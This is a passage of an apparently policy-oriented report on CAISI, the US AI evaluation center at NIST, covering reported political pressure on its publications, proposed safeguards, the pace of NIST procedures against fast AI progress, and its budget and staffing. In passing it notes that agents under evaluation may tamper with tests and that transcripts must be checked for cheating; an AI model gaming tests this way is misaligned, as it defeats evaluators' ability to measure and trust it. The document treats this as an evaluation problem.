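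Much of what the public knows about political pressure on CAISI comes from two news stories. One is the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal article. The other is the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November. Both rely on unnamed sources for their most serious claims. The table lists those claims separately from the better-established facts.

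| Month | Established | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days | Some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic |
| May | An announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the web | White House officials told CAISI to remove it |
| June | A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was "working closely together" | Officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the new executive order |
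| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months | |
| August | Members of Congress asked for explanations | |
| November | CAISI still had no permanent director | Its officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office |

If the unnamed officials are right, Burns lost his job because of his former employer. Like the complaints about Christiano in 2024, this points to a lasting difficulty. People who know frontier models well have often worked for one of a few companies, each with rivals and political enemies.

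Fall's departure is less clearly political. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a confirmed resignation. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote at one point that Fall resigned and at another cited reports that the White House ousted him. The resignation account has better support. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run the rest of NIST.

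The June request is the most direct threat to CAISI's neutrality, and the evidence for it is fairly good but not conclusive. The Journal's sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind it. Some officials resented his growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so they may have had their own reasons to talk to a reporter. The spokeswoman praised Cairncross but, in her quoted statement, neither confirmed nor denied the request. CAISI kept testing models internally, and none of the sources claimed that anyone had altered a result.

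Members of both parties have objected. Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. On 13 August, Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify, by 1 September, the departures, the missing web page and the blocked reports.

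Congress may have trouble getting answers from the Commerce Department. In *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, October 2026), the committee's senior Democrat complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint was about the whole department and did not mention CAISI.

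The November claim comes from two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. CNA had reported in October that officials from the center would move to the White House.

### What CAISI still publishes

The Associated Press overstated the change when it also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 both came out in July, after the reported request to stop, and the advice it wrote with the NSA and CISA followed in October. On 24 November it released a draft on human uplift studies, a gap in the earlier guidance, and announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI.) NIST will take public comments on the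 draft until 22 February.

Other parts of NIST have also kept publishing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. In October, NIST staff and a coauthor from the nonprofit research organization MITRE published ten principles for managing the identities of AI agents, summarized in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

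Work on methods has continued with little sign of interference, apart from the change of vocabulary. The same can't be said of assessments of American models, but the June request can't fully explain this, because CAISI's only published evaluations of unreleased American models date from 2024. Even its comparisons of Chinese models with American ones have become vaguer. The GLM-5.2 report named the American models, while the Kimi K3 assessment later that month compared Kimi with what Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, called "top, unnamed US models."

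Selective publication can mislead people even if every number is right. An inspector who checks ten shop scales might find four faulty, two in foreign-owned shops and two in domestic ones. If he is allowed to report only on the foreign-owned shops, he makes no measurement error, but shoppers will probably conclude that the domestic scales are fine.

CAISI's goals also make it harder for the center to be neutral. NIST told its outside advisory committee in March 2026 that the center's focus areas included supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI." According to a copy of CAISI's web page on Longterm Wiki, its duties also include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. A center with these goals has less reason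 to publicize faults in American models, and foreign governments have less reason to treat it as neutral, although the goals don't make its scores for Chinese models wrong.

One omission doesn't fit this pattern. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and publish the results where appropriate. CAISI did so for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, but Khanna cites reports that CAISI left such findings out of its latest evaluations. Suppressing them would not have helped any American company, so a general reluctance to publish or a shortage of staff seems a more likely reason than favoritism toward American industry.

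### Would another agency be safer?

NIST's defenders can reply that any agency under the president is open to the same pressure. Recent events mostly support them.

The Commerce Department currently looks like a bad place to produce unwelcome numbers. On 19 August it revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing the change. The policy no longer lists "protection from inappropriate influence" among the hallmarks of scientific integrity, according to WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026). In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said the department had also dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay and alteration. Her letter is about economic and census data and doesn't discuss NIST, but the policy applies to the department's agencies, including NIST.

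Other departments offer little more protection. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, after a weak jobs report. The Pentagon has an office that exists to test weapons independently of the people who buy them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary's order to shrink the office led to cuts of about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The office later removed its reports from its public website because, a defense official said, foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of the military's weaknesses from them.

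Moving CAISI to another department would therefore not make it neutral. NIST even has a small advantage as its home, because an attack on CAISI also risks damaging the reputation of an institute that much of American industry relies on. For the same reason, McBride worried that trouble at the AI center would spread to the rest of NIST. That is more likely now that NIST's director is also acting head of CAISI and has to answer for both.

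Another reply is that closeness to the White House may be worth some loss of independence. Some people told the Associated Press that the closeness could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The UK AI Security Institute gives this argument some support. Transformer points out that the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former official of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director in 2025. Transformer considers the institute more influential within the British government than CAISI is within the American one, and the institute has continued to publish.

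An evaluator can brief ministers in private and still publish its results, as long as everyone knows who makes which decisions. The arrangement described by the two former officials is informal, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House office only sees the results first or can also hold them back. A written agreement that gave the office early access to reports, but no control over their contents or timing, would offer most of the influence with less risk to neutrality.

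### Trust or comfort?

OpenAI has been one of CAISI's strongest supporters. In June it called for the center to get more resources and responsibilities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies. OpenAI also lobbied officials to preserve the center's power, according to the Journal's sources.

OpenAI may think CAISI is good at its job, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer CAISI to the alternatives. CAISI can't block a release, and its tests of unreleased models have usually not been made public. Analysts told the Journal that the process in the June order could bring in security officials who might judge a model risky and slow its deployment. A company that wants to avoid this would support CAISI whether or not it thought the center's tests were good.

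The testing agreements are better evidence of trust. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are competitors, and all have agreed to work with the center. They would be unlikely to agree if they expected it to leak their secrets to one another. But a company can trust an evaluator to keep secrets without trusting it to report a damaging result fairly, and the public needs the second kind of trust more.

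A company shows that kind of trust when it accepts criticism in public. OpenAI and Anthropic did this to some extent in 2024 by taking part in the published pre-deployment tests. More recently, according to Transformer, the companies' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or someone may have preferred to keep its findings private. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't infer much from the companies' praise.

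A more telling test would be whether OpenAI supports a rule that CAISI must publish its results on OpenAI's models, including the bad ones.

### Safeguards

Transformer suggests that writing CAISI's role into law would help protect it from politics. This would make the center harder to abolish, but much would depend on the law's details. Three commonly proposed protections have each failed somewhere in the US government since 2025.

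A fixed term is meant to stop a president from replacing a director who reports bad news. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had a four-year term, but Trump fired her less than halfway through it. A term protects a director better if the president may end it only for a stated cause, such as misconduct. The Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to impose such limits, so CAISI's supporters can't count on them. Even a term without that protection would have some value, because a president who removed a director after four days would be openly departing from the term set by law.

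The Pentagon's testing office must by law put its annual reports online, but now only people with a government-issued card can read them. Members of Congress who complained could at least cite that law, whereas no law requires CAISI to publish its reports.

A stronger duty would make publication the default. CAISI would have to release its scores, test conditions and uncertainties within 90 days of a model's release, after giving the developer time to correct errors and fix dangerous flaws. It could keep attack methods and trade secrets in a confidential annex. Any official who wanted to withhold more would have to sign a public notice naming the model and giving a reason. Readers would then at least know how many results were missing. At present they don't know who decided to withhold most of CAISI's evaluations, or why.

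Outside review rescued Astin in 1953 and led to changes at NIST in 2014. But it needs protection, because the administration ended several expert advisory committees on economic and census data in March 2025, according to Warren's letter. NIST's main advisory committee is harder to abolish because it exists by law. That committee or the National Academies could examine a sample of CAISI's unpublished evaluations each year, with security clearances for the members who need them. The reviewers should also check which parts of a test came from the NSA, and whether CAISI's staff understood those parts well enough to reject them.

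Foreign partners could provide a further check. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared about six weeks after the reported request to stop publishing. Nobody has shown that British involvement led to its publication, but an American official can't easily suppress a result that a British institute also holds. An agreement that let either institute publish their joint results would make suppression harder, although the two governments could still agree to withhold them.

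## Are its procedures fast enough?

A duty to publish within 90 days makes sense only for a body that can test a model in a few weeks. NIST is better known for documents that take years, so skeptics consider it too slow to evaluate frontier AI.

Critics who call metrology institutes slow conflate three kinds of work. Committees at standards bodies agree on formal standards. NIST writes guidance itself and issues it after public comment. It can also test a particular model without agreement from competitors or the public.

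### Votes, comments and tests

Many formal standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. The members vote on whether to start a project. A working group of experts then writes a draft, a committee comments on it, and the members vote on the resulting draft over about twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO normally allows up to three years for the whole process. Some projects move far more slowly. For example, the vocabulary of metrology that went to a vote in 2026 will replace an edition from 2008.

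Slow standards-writing can delay the rules that depend on it. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow. NIST takes part in standards committees but does not run them, and the US vote in ISO belongs to a private body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Any agency that led AI evaluation would have to work with the same committees, so their slowness does not count against NIST in particular.

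When NIST writes its own guidance, it publishes a draft, takes comments for a month or more, and issues a revised final version, sometimes after a second draft. Nobody votes, and NIST can reject any comment. A test campaign is simpler still, because evaluators can start as soon as they have the model and the tests.

ISO considers a draft to have consensus when no important group still firmly opposes it on a substantial point, even if some members disagree. People accept the delay this causes because they are more willing to use a method they helped to write, and because outsiders catch mistakes. A method can also favor one competitor. For example, limiting every model to 1 million tokens favors models that reason briefly, and the other developers will want to argue about the limit before anyone publishes scores.

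Comments substantially changed NIST AI 800-1, a guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models. More than 70 experts responded to the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST then added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on hacking, and on chemical and biological threats. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it, and adapted the advice for developers of open models. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The comments probably made the guide more workable, but they probably also let organizations with time to write long comments get their way.

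### How long NIST takes

| Project | First public step | Latest step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) | January 1997, plan announced | November 2001, final standard | Nearly 5 years |
| Encryption to withstand quantum computers | December 2016, call for designs | August 2024, first three standards | 7 years 8 months |
| AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021, request for information | January 2023, first version | 18 months |
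| AI 800-1, on misuse | July 2024, first draft | January 2025, second draft | 6 months |
| AI 800-2, on benchmark tests | January 2026, first draft | March 2026, end of comments | 2 months |
| AI 800-3, on statistical models | February 2026, finished report | | |
| SP 2400-801, on uplift studies | November 2026, first draft | February 2027, end of comments | 3 months |

The two encryption projects took longest, with good reason. The candidate that two Belgian researchers broke in an hour in 2022 had been open to attempts to break it for more than four years, so a faster competition might have approved it. AES has now been in use for 25 years, so five years of preparation seems worthwhile. Mistakes in voluntary advice on testing do less harm, because NIST can correct the advice more easily than the world can replace its encryption.

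NIST's June 2026 list of CAISI posts includes no final version of AI 800-1 or AI 800-2. The second comment period for AI 800-1 ended in March 2025, so public comment explains little of its delay. The more likely cause is a change of priorities, since President Trump took office five days after the second draft came out and immediately revoked Biden's order on AI.

NIST can publish research without first collecting public comments. Jamison reported in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that NIST released AI 800-3 while it was still collecting comments on AI 800-2. NIST can also consult members of its consortium, which is quicker than asking the public but gives more influence to the organizations that joined. It held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and issued the ten practices it wrote with the NSA and CISA five months later, on 16 October.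 Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions feedback from a task group in the consortium. NIST announced the workshop report only in November, after the practices had come out.

Test campaigns can be much faster. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the model's files. After that release, no government could have stopped people from downloading them. The speed reduced the precision of the results. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its uncertainty interval was wider than those of the other models.

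### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how much progress two years of drafting could miss. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that it has doubled every 89 days for models since 2024 and about every 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the stricter 80% success rate, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. At these rates, the time horizon would double roughly four to eight times in two years.

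| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.7 | 13 times |
| 4.2 months (UK institute) | 5.7 | 52 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 6 | 64 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 8.2 | About 300 times |

If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when NIST published a first draft, the best model by the final version might handle tasks of 13 to 300 hours. Most of that range is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable results. METR also lowered its recent time horizons by up to 20% in March 2026, so the 89-day doubling time may be slightly too short. Even an increase to 13 hours would be a big change for anyone writing about what models can do.

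Scores on single benchmarks have risen just as quickly. When Epoch AI, a research organization, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of these very hard math problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. The corrected version of Tier 4 stayed useful for about three months.

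Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.50% for the models available when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory.

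A simple calculation suggests how long a test can last. In the statistical model CAISI uses, the information that one answer gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.03 when p is 97%, so an evaluator needs almost nine times as many questions to locate the model equally well. With METR's curve and the invented slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, the number of doublings that takes a model from 50% to 97% on a task is

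log(0.97 / 0.03) / 0.7 ≈ 5

Five doublings take about 15 months if each takes 89 days, or 20 months if each takes four months. A well-chosen test that NIST recommends in a first draft could therefore be nearly useless by the end of a two-year process.

### Do methods age more slowly?

NIST's defenders can reply that its guidance mostly covers methods, and that methods stay useful longer than the tests they are applied to. A slow body could then set the methods while others quickly updated the test questions.

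CAISI's statistical methods have aged much better than its benchmarks. Psychologists developed the statistical model behind its overall scores in the mid-twentieth century for student exams. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it fitted the same kind of model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. The four AI models in its main comparison all scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one of them. GPQA-Diamond, which NIST AI 800-3 had used to demonstrate its methods, was nearly as saturated by then, but the report's formulas work just as well on harder questions.

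A published draft can also serve some of the purposes of a final version. The international network of AI institutes built on the draft of AI 800-2 without waiting for the final version. As long as the advice is voluntary, an evaluator can follow a draft on the day it appears. Delay matters more when a contract or law has to refer to a settled text.

Broad guidance can stay useful after an unexpected development if NIST is willing to add to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, too late for the framework to cover chatbots in much detail. NIST kept the framework's general steps and published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. This was a sensible approach, but developers went 18 months without specific advice.

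The reply is weaker for AI agents, which have changed the form of tests as well as their difficulty. A method for question-and-answer tests can assume that each answer is right or wrong and that the model only answers, but an agent may finish part of a task, run out of budget or tamper with the test. CAISI left PortBench, its test of rewriting programs, out of the DeepSeek cost comparison because its method for comparing costs could not yet handle PortBench's partial credit.

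Agents raise extra questions about their reliability, the software around the model and the sealed environment in which it works. The international network, NAAIMES (2026), gave these as reasons for leaving agents out of its guidance, although it noted that many of its practices still apply to them. Advice to report error bars and set a clear objective remains useful. But the result of a hacking test depends heavily on these extra factors, and governments had already been running such tests on agents for more than a year when the guidance came out.

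NIST's response so far is another draft, a four-stage procedure called the "TEVV-Athlon" that it proposed in August 2026. Organizations can use it to design their own evaluations. ANSI (2026) describes it as customizable and meant for agents as well as older kinds of AI. A framework this flexible should go out of date slowly, but results will be harder to compare if every organization designs its own test.

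### Are the tests renewed quickly enough?

The division of labor also depends on somebody replacing the tests in time, and NIST looks slow at this. It signed its agreement with Scale AI in February 2025, and FedScoop reported the first resulting benchmark, DualChem, in late October 2026. Those 20 months are about as long as the useful life calculated above, although NIST and Scale AI may not have started on DualChem right away. The best model scored 67% when DualChem came out. If the same curve applied to its chemistry questions, that model's successors would reach 97% after four more doublings, or within 12 to 16 months. Keeping the test secret won't prevent this, because the models will still get better at chemistry.

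The AI Technology Evaluation, NIST's program of tests on unseen data, is also starting cautiously. It will expand in four phases, and the first accepts only a few outside models and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The errors in FrontierMath show why caution can be useful. Public comment couldn't have caught them without revealing the test problems, so an organization that keeps a test secret needs a few trusted reviewers who can check it quickly.

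Fast campaigns can hide this weakness for a while. CAISI tested Kimi K3 within a week because Carnegie Mellon University had already built one of the tests and the UK institute had built the other. CAISI also keeps using some tests after they have become less useful. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had found faulty grading in at least 59.4% of the 138 hard problems it checked. CAISI still included the test in its DeepSeek evaluation two months later. Keeping an old benchmark makes it easier to compare new models with earlier ones, but CAISI shouldn't have given SWE-bench Verified the same weight as PortBench in the software score.

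### Which jobs suffer

Of the five jobs that "leading" could mean, maintaining reference tasks suffers most from slow procedures. A certified lead solution may stay useful for years, so NIST can spend a long time preparing it. But a set of hacking tasks may last little more than a year. NIST would need to have a replacement ready by then, which means developing several sets at once and retiring them on a schedule.

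Slow procedures are less of a problem for setting methods, provided NIST keeps its advice on statistics and reporting separate from its advice on agents and updates the agent advice at least once a year. Waiting for ISO to standardize tests of agents would be a mistake, but a formal standard for reporting results could still be worth three years of work.

Some delay is acceptable when comparing evaluators on an open model, because every laboratory can keep the same files. If the model is closed, the laboratories have to finish before the developer changes or withdraws it.

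NIST's procedures are mostly fast enough for testing new models. Its comment procedures don't prevent CAISI from testing a model in a week. The reported White House request to stop publishing and the lack of a permanent director that the Associated Press described are bigger obstacles, and neither is related to consensus.

A release decision may also have to be made within days, which leaves no time for public comment on the result. If Congress gave an agency the power to delay releases, the agency could consult in advance on which results should delay a model and what evidence a developer would need to lift the delay. It would have to revise those thresholds often, because a threshold tied to one benchmark would become obsolete when the benchmark did.

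## Can it attract the staff and money?

Testing a model within a week and replacing old tests every year take skilled people and the money to pay them. CAISI has too few people and a small budget. Government pay limits and low funding from Congress could cause the same shortage at any agency, though skeptics often blame it on NIST's background in physical science.

### What the work requires

Suppose CAISI wants to test a new model on 300 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. An engineer first has to build the agent setup, the software that lets the model run commands and keep track of a long job. A weak setup lowers the score, as probably happened when CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1. Someone then has to run 1,500 attempts in sealed environments and restart the ones that crash. If each attempt uses 2.5 million tokens at an invented price of $5 per million, the bill is

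1,500 × 2.5 × $5 = $18,750

Testing four models under five setups each on just one benchmark would cost $375,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that a research center of this kind would need millions of dollars of computing a year. That is far less than the tens or hundreds of millions it can cost to train a large model.

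The staff also have to check the transcripts for cheating. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than six weeks to read all 1,500. Automated scanners shorten the job, but someone who knows how to attack computers has to check what they flag. In biology, an expert has to judge whether a model's laboratory plan would work and which steps a beginner would get wrong.

In December 2025 CAISI was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, experts in hacking and biosecurity, structural biologists, and people who know how to validate measurements. Only the last group is well represented at NIST. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, its main research account had 2,450 positions in fiscal 2026, including 1,188 in core metrology and 93 in AI.

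NIST also had 199 positions in cybersecurity and privacy and 150 in biotechnology, but these specialists often do a different kind of work from AI evaluation. For example, NIST developed a reference antibody so that drug makers could check their instruments, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A biologist who can develop one may not know how much a chatbot's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

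CAISI has still hired some very good people, but its main problem is that it has so few of them. Transformer reports that many observers rate its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and Paul Christiano, whose appointment caused the dispute in 2024, was still there in July 2026.

### Ten million dollars or fifty-five?

Accounts of the budget differ because they count different things. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement Congress issued to explain its spending law for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). NIST gets "no less than $55,000,000" for its AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" is for CAISI. The $55 million is therefore a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, and the $10 million is a maximum for CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations read the figures the same way in a letter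 asking Congress for more funding.

| Amount for fiscal 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | All of NIST, including $663 million for local projects that members of Congress chose |
| $55 million | Minimum for AI work across NIST |
| $10 million | Maximum for CAISI in Congress's statement |
| $11 million | CAISI's base budget by NIST's count |
| $15 million | Transformer's total for CAISI, with half of a $10 million award from a federal technology fund |

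The award is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. Transformer calls it a loan, while a congresswoman quoted in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* called it a one-time grant. She and a Republican colleague had unsuccessfully requested another $10 million in regular funding. NIST (2024) had also requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 more positions for AI in fiscal 2025. But CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

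For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for another $16 million and 34 positions for CAISI. Pay and benefits make up about a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and services. The request mentions biological threats, but the new staff would include nobody with biology in their job title, compared with two "senior cyber offense specialists". NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models that year with the extra money and four without it.

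The same request would cut fundamental and applied metrology by $53 million. A larger CAISI doesn't require that cut, but metrologists at NIST may reasonably see AI as a competitor for money.

In June, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law. In November, the Associated Press still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

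NIST doesn't list CAISI's staff separately in its budget request. The planned increase comes to about $470,000 per new position, including computing and contracts. If CAISI spends its existing $11 million at the same rate, it has about 23 positions. This is a rough guess and doesn't include guest researchers.

More money wouldn't immediately produce more staff. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI, but NIST committed only $38 million of it. NIST had 81 AI positions but used only the equivalent of 67 full-time workers. A government-wide hiring freeze that began in January 2025 probably contributed to the shortfall. NIST planned to catch up in fiscal 2026 by committing $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

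The rest of NIST has been shrinking. Its research account lost 225 positions between fiscal 2025 and 2026, including 120 in core metrology, while AI gained 12. Many of the lost positions were probably already vacant, since NIST expected slightly more full-time years of work in 2026 than in 2025. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that money for NIST's own laboratory research fell by $13 million in fiscal 2026, even though the headline total rose by $690 million. CAISI has also lost staff, including two directors since April.

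### The pay gap

Most federal employees have their pay capped at just under $200,000 a year. The Federation of American Scientists writes that new PhDs at AI companies frequently receive twice the cap in total compensation, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap.

| Job | Approximate yearly pay |
|---|---|
| New AI scientist in NIST's 2027 request | $144,000 or $169,000 |
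| Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, advertised in 2025 | £65,000–145,000 (about $85,000–190,000) |
| Most federal employees, maximum | Just under $200,000 |
| New PhD at an AI company | $400,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | $1 million or more |

The company figures include shares and bonuses, but salaries alone are well above the cap. In 2025, Anthropic often advertised research engineer salaries starting around $300,000.

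CAISI can't afford to match this. Paying $400,000 to each of the 29 technical staff in its request would take $11.6 million of the $16 million increase, and $400,000 would attract only people straight out of graduate school.

Some good researchers will accept lower pay. The Federation of American Scientists says many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs that pay much less, because they want more freedom in their research. CAISI can offer work on unreleased models and on national security. But the reported White House request to stop publishing assessments makes CAISI less attractive to anyone who would take a pay cut to publish.

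### Is NIST the problem?

Comparing CAISI with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body outside the metrology system, can help separate the two explanations. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80–90 million. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff.

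Higher pay doesn't explain the difference, since the top advertised UK salary is close to the American cap. A government evaluator can therefore build a much larger team without matching the companies' pay. The UK institute does face less competition for staff, because London has fewer extremely well-paid AI jobs than San Francisco. It also has strong support from ministers and more money per employee, which helps with computing and outside contracts.

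None of these advantages comes from being outside a metrology institute. A testing center in the Energy Department that got $10 million a year from Congress would probably be about as small as CAISI.

NIST has some recruitment problems of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* cites a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that NIST struggled to attract specialists because of low pay and competition for talent, but also because of a gender-imbalanced culture and a failure to pass on knowledge when people left. AI engineers may also not think to apply to an institute best known for clocks and weights. CAISI tries to overcome this by describing itself as "a startup within government" and running offices in San Francisco and Washington, away from NIST's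 main campuses in Maryland and Colorado.

The evidence therefore suggests that CAISI's shortage of staff and money is due mainly to Congress and federal hiring rules, and less to NIST's own culture. The evidence that NIST itself is responsible would be stronger if Congress raised CAISI's budget to the UK level and NIST still couldn't fill the positions.

### Ways to get more people

The simplest remedy is special hiring authority. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants, which can save months but doesn't raise the pay cap. Another rule allows salaries of about $250,000 for a few critical positions, if the government's personnel office approves. That might persuade a candidate already tempted by the job, but a senior researcher can earn far more at a company.

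Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Short appointments suit people who would give up a high salary for two years but not for a whole career. But a team of 24 whose members each stay two years has to replace one person a month, and NIST already has trouble passing on what departing staff know.

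NIST has more experience with guest researchers. In 2024 it had about 2,700 associates from universities, companies and other agencies, alongside 3,400 employees, according to the Institute for Progress. Dan Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for a discovery he made as a guest there in 1982. A guest's home institution can keep paying their salary, so the federal pay cap doesn't apply. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets universities and nonprofits lend people to federal agencies for a limited time. Borrowing researchers costs CAISI little, but the lender decides whom to spare, and a university's best AI researchers may be reluctant to leave their students and projects.

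Research agreements let CAISI use outside experts without hiring them. CAISI's parent institute awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a research center on AI measurement, and Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark under another agreement. These agreements add capacity quickly, but CAISI has the most trouble recruiting the people who could check its partners' work.

Two more ambitious proposals would create new organizations. The first is a NIST foundation, a nonprofit that Congress would set up to raise private money for NIST's work. The Institute for Progress suggests the foundation could pay fellows closer to industry salaries and place them at NIST under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The foundation could also run prize competitions for new benchmarks or pay for quick tests of new models. Since the 1980s, Congress has created seven such foundations to support research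 agencies. On average they have raised $67 for every federal dollar they received, though this ratio doesn't measure how well they spent the money. The CDC Foundation, which supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has raised $2.2 billion since 1995.

Donors may expect something in return. The Federation of American Scientists describes allegations that the National Football League tried to influence who carried out a brain injury study it was funding through a similar foundation. Coca-Cola's donations to the CDC Foundation for research on diet and obesity also drew criticism. Some of the richest potential donors for AI testing would be AI companies and their investors. The Federation proposes banning anonymous donations and keeping donors out of decisions about projects. A foundation that paid CAISI's testers should also refuse money from any company whose models they test.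 Even then, the foundation would depend on donors' continued interest, so it would suit fellowships and prizes better than a permanent testing team.

The Federation's other proposal is a National AI Laboratory at the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development center, so the government would pay for it and set its goals, but an outside organization would run it and employ the staff, as Caltech does at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such a center can pay more than an agency and hire faster, and its long-term contract gives researchers more security than a fellowship.

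The Federation proposes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, the Federation points to an existing software engineering center with about 700 staff and a $130 million budget. Even the prototype would probably cost more than CAISI does now, so it would need new money from Congress.

Setting up a center like this takes about 18 months. If models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they would grow more than 20-fold before it opened. The Commerce Department would also have to show that it has enough expertise to judge the center's work, so it would still need a capable CAISI. Similar centers have had problems with excessive supervision and with drifting into work outside their mission. The center is still the better proposal for a large, lasting team because it deals with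 both pay and hiring rules, though a larger CAISI could start work sooner.

### Hiring from the companies under test

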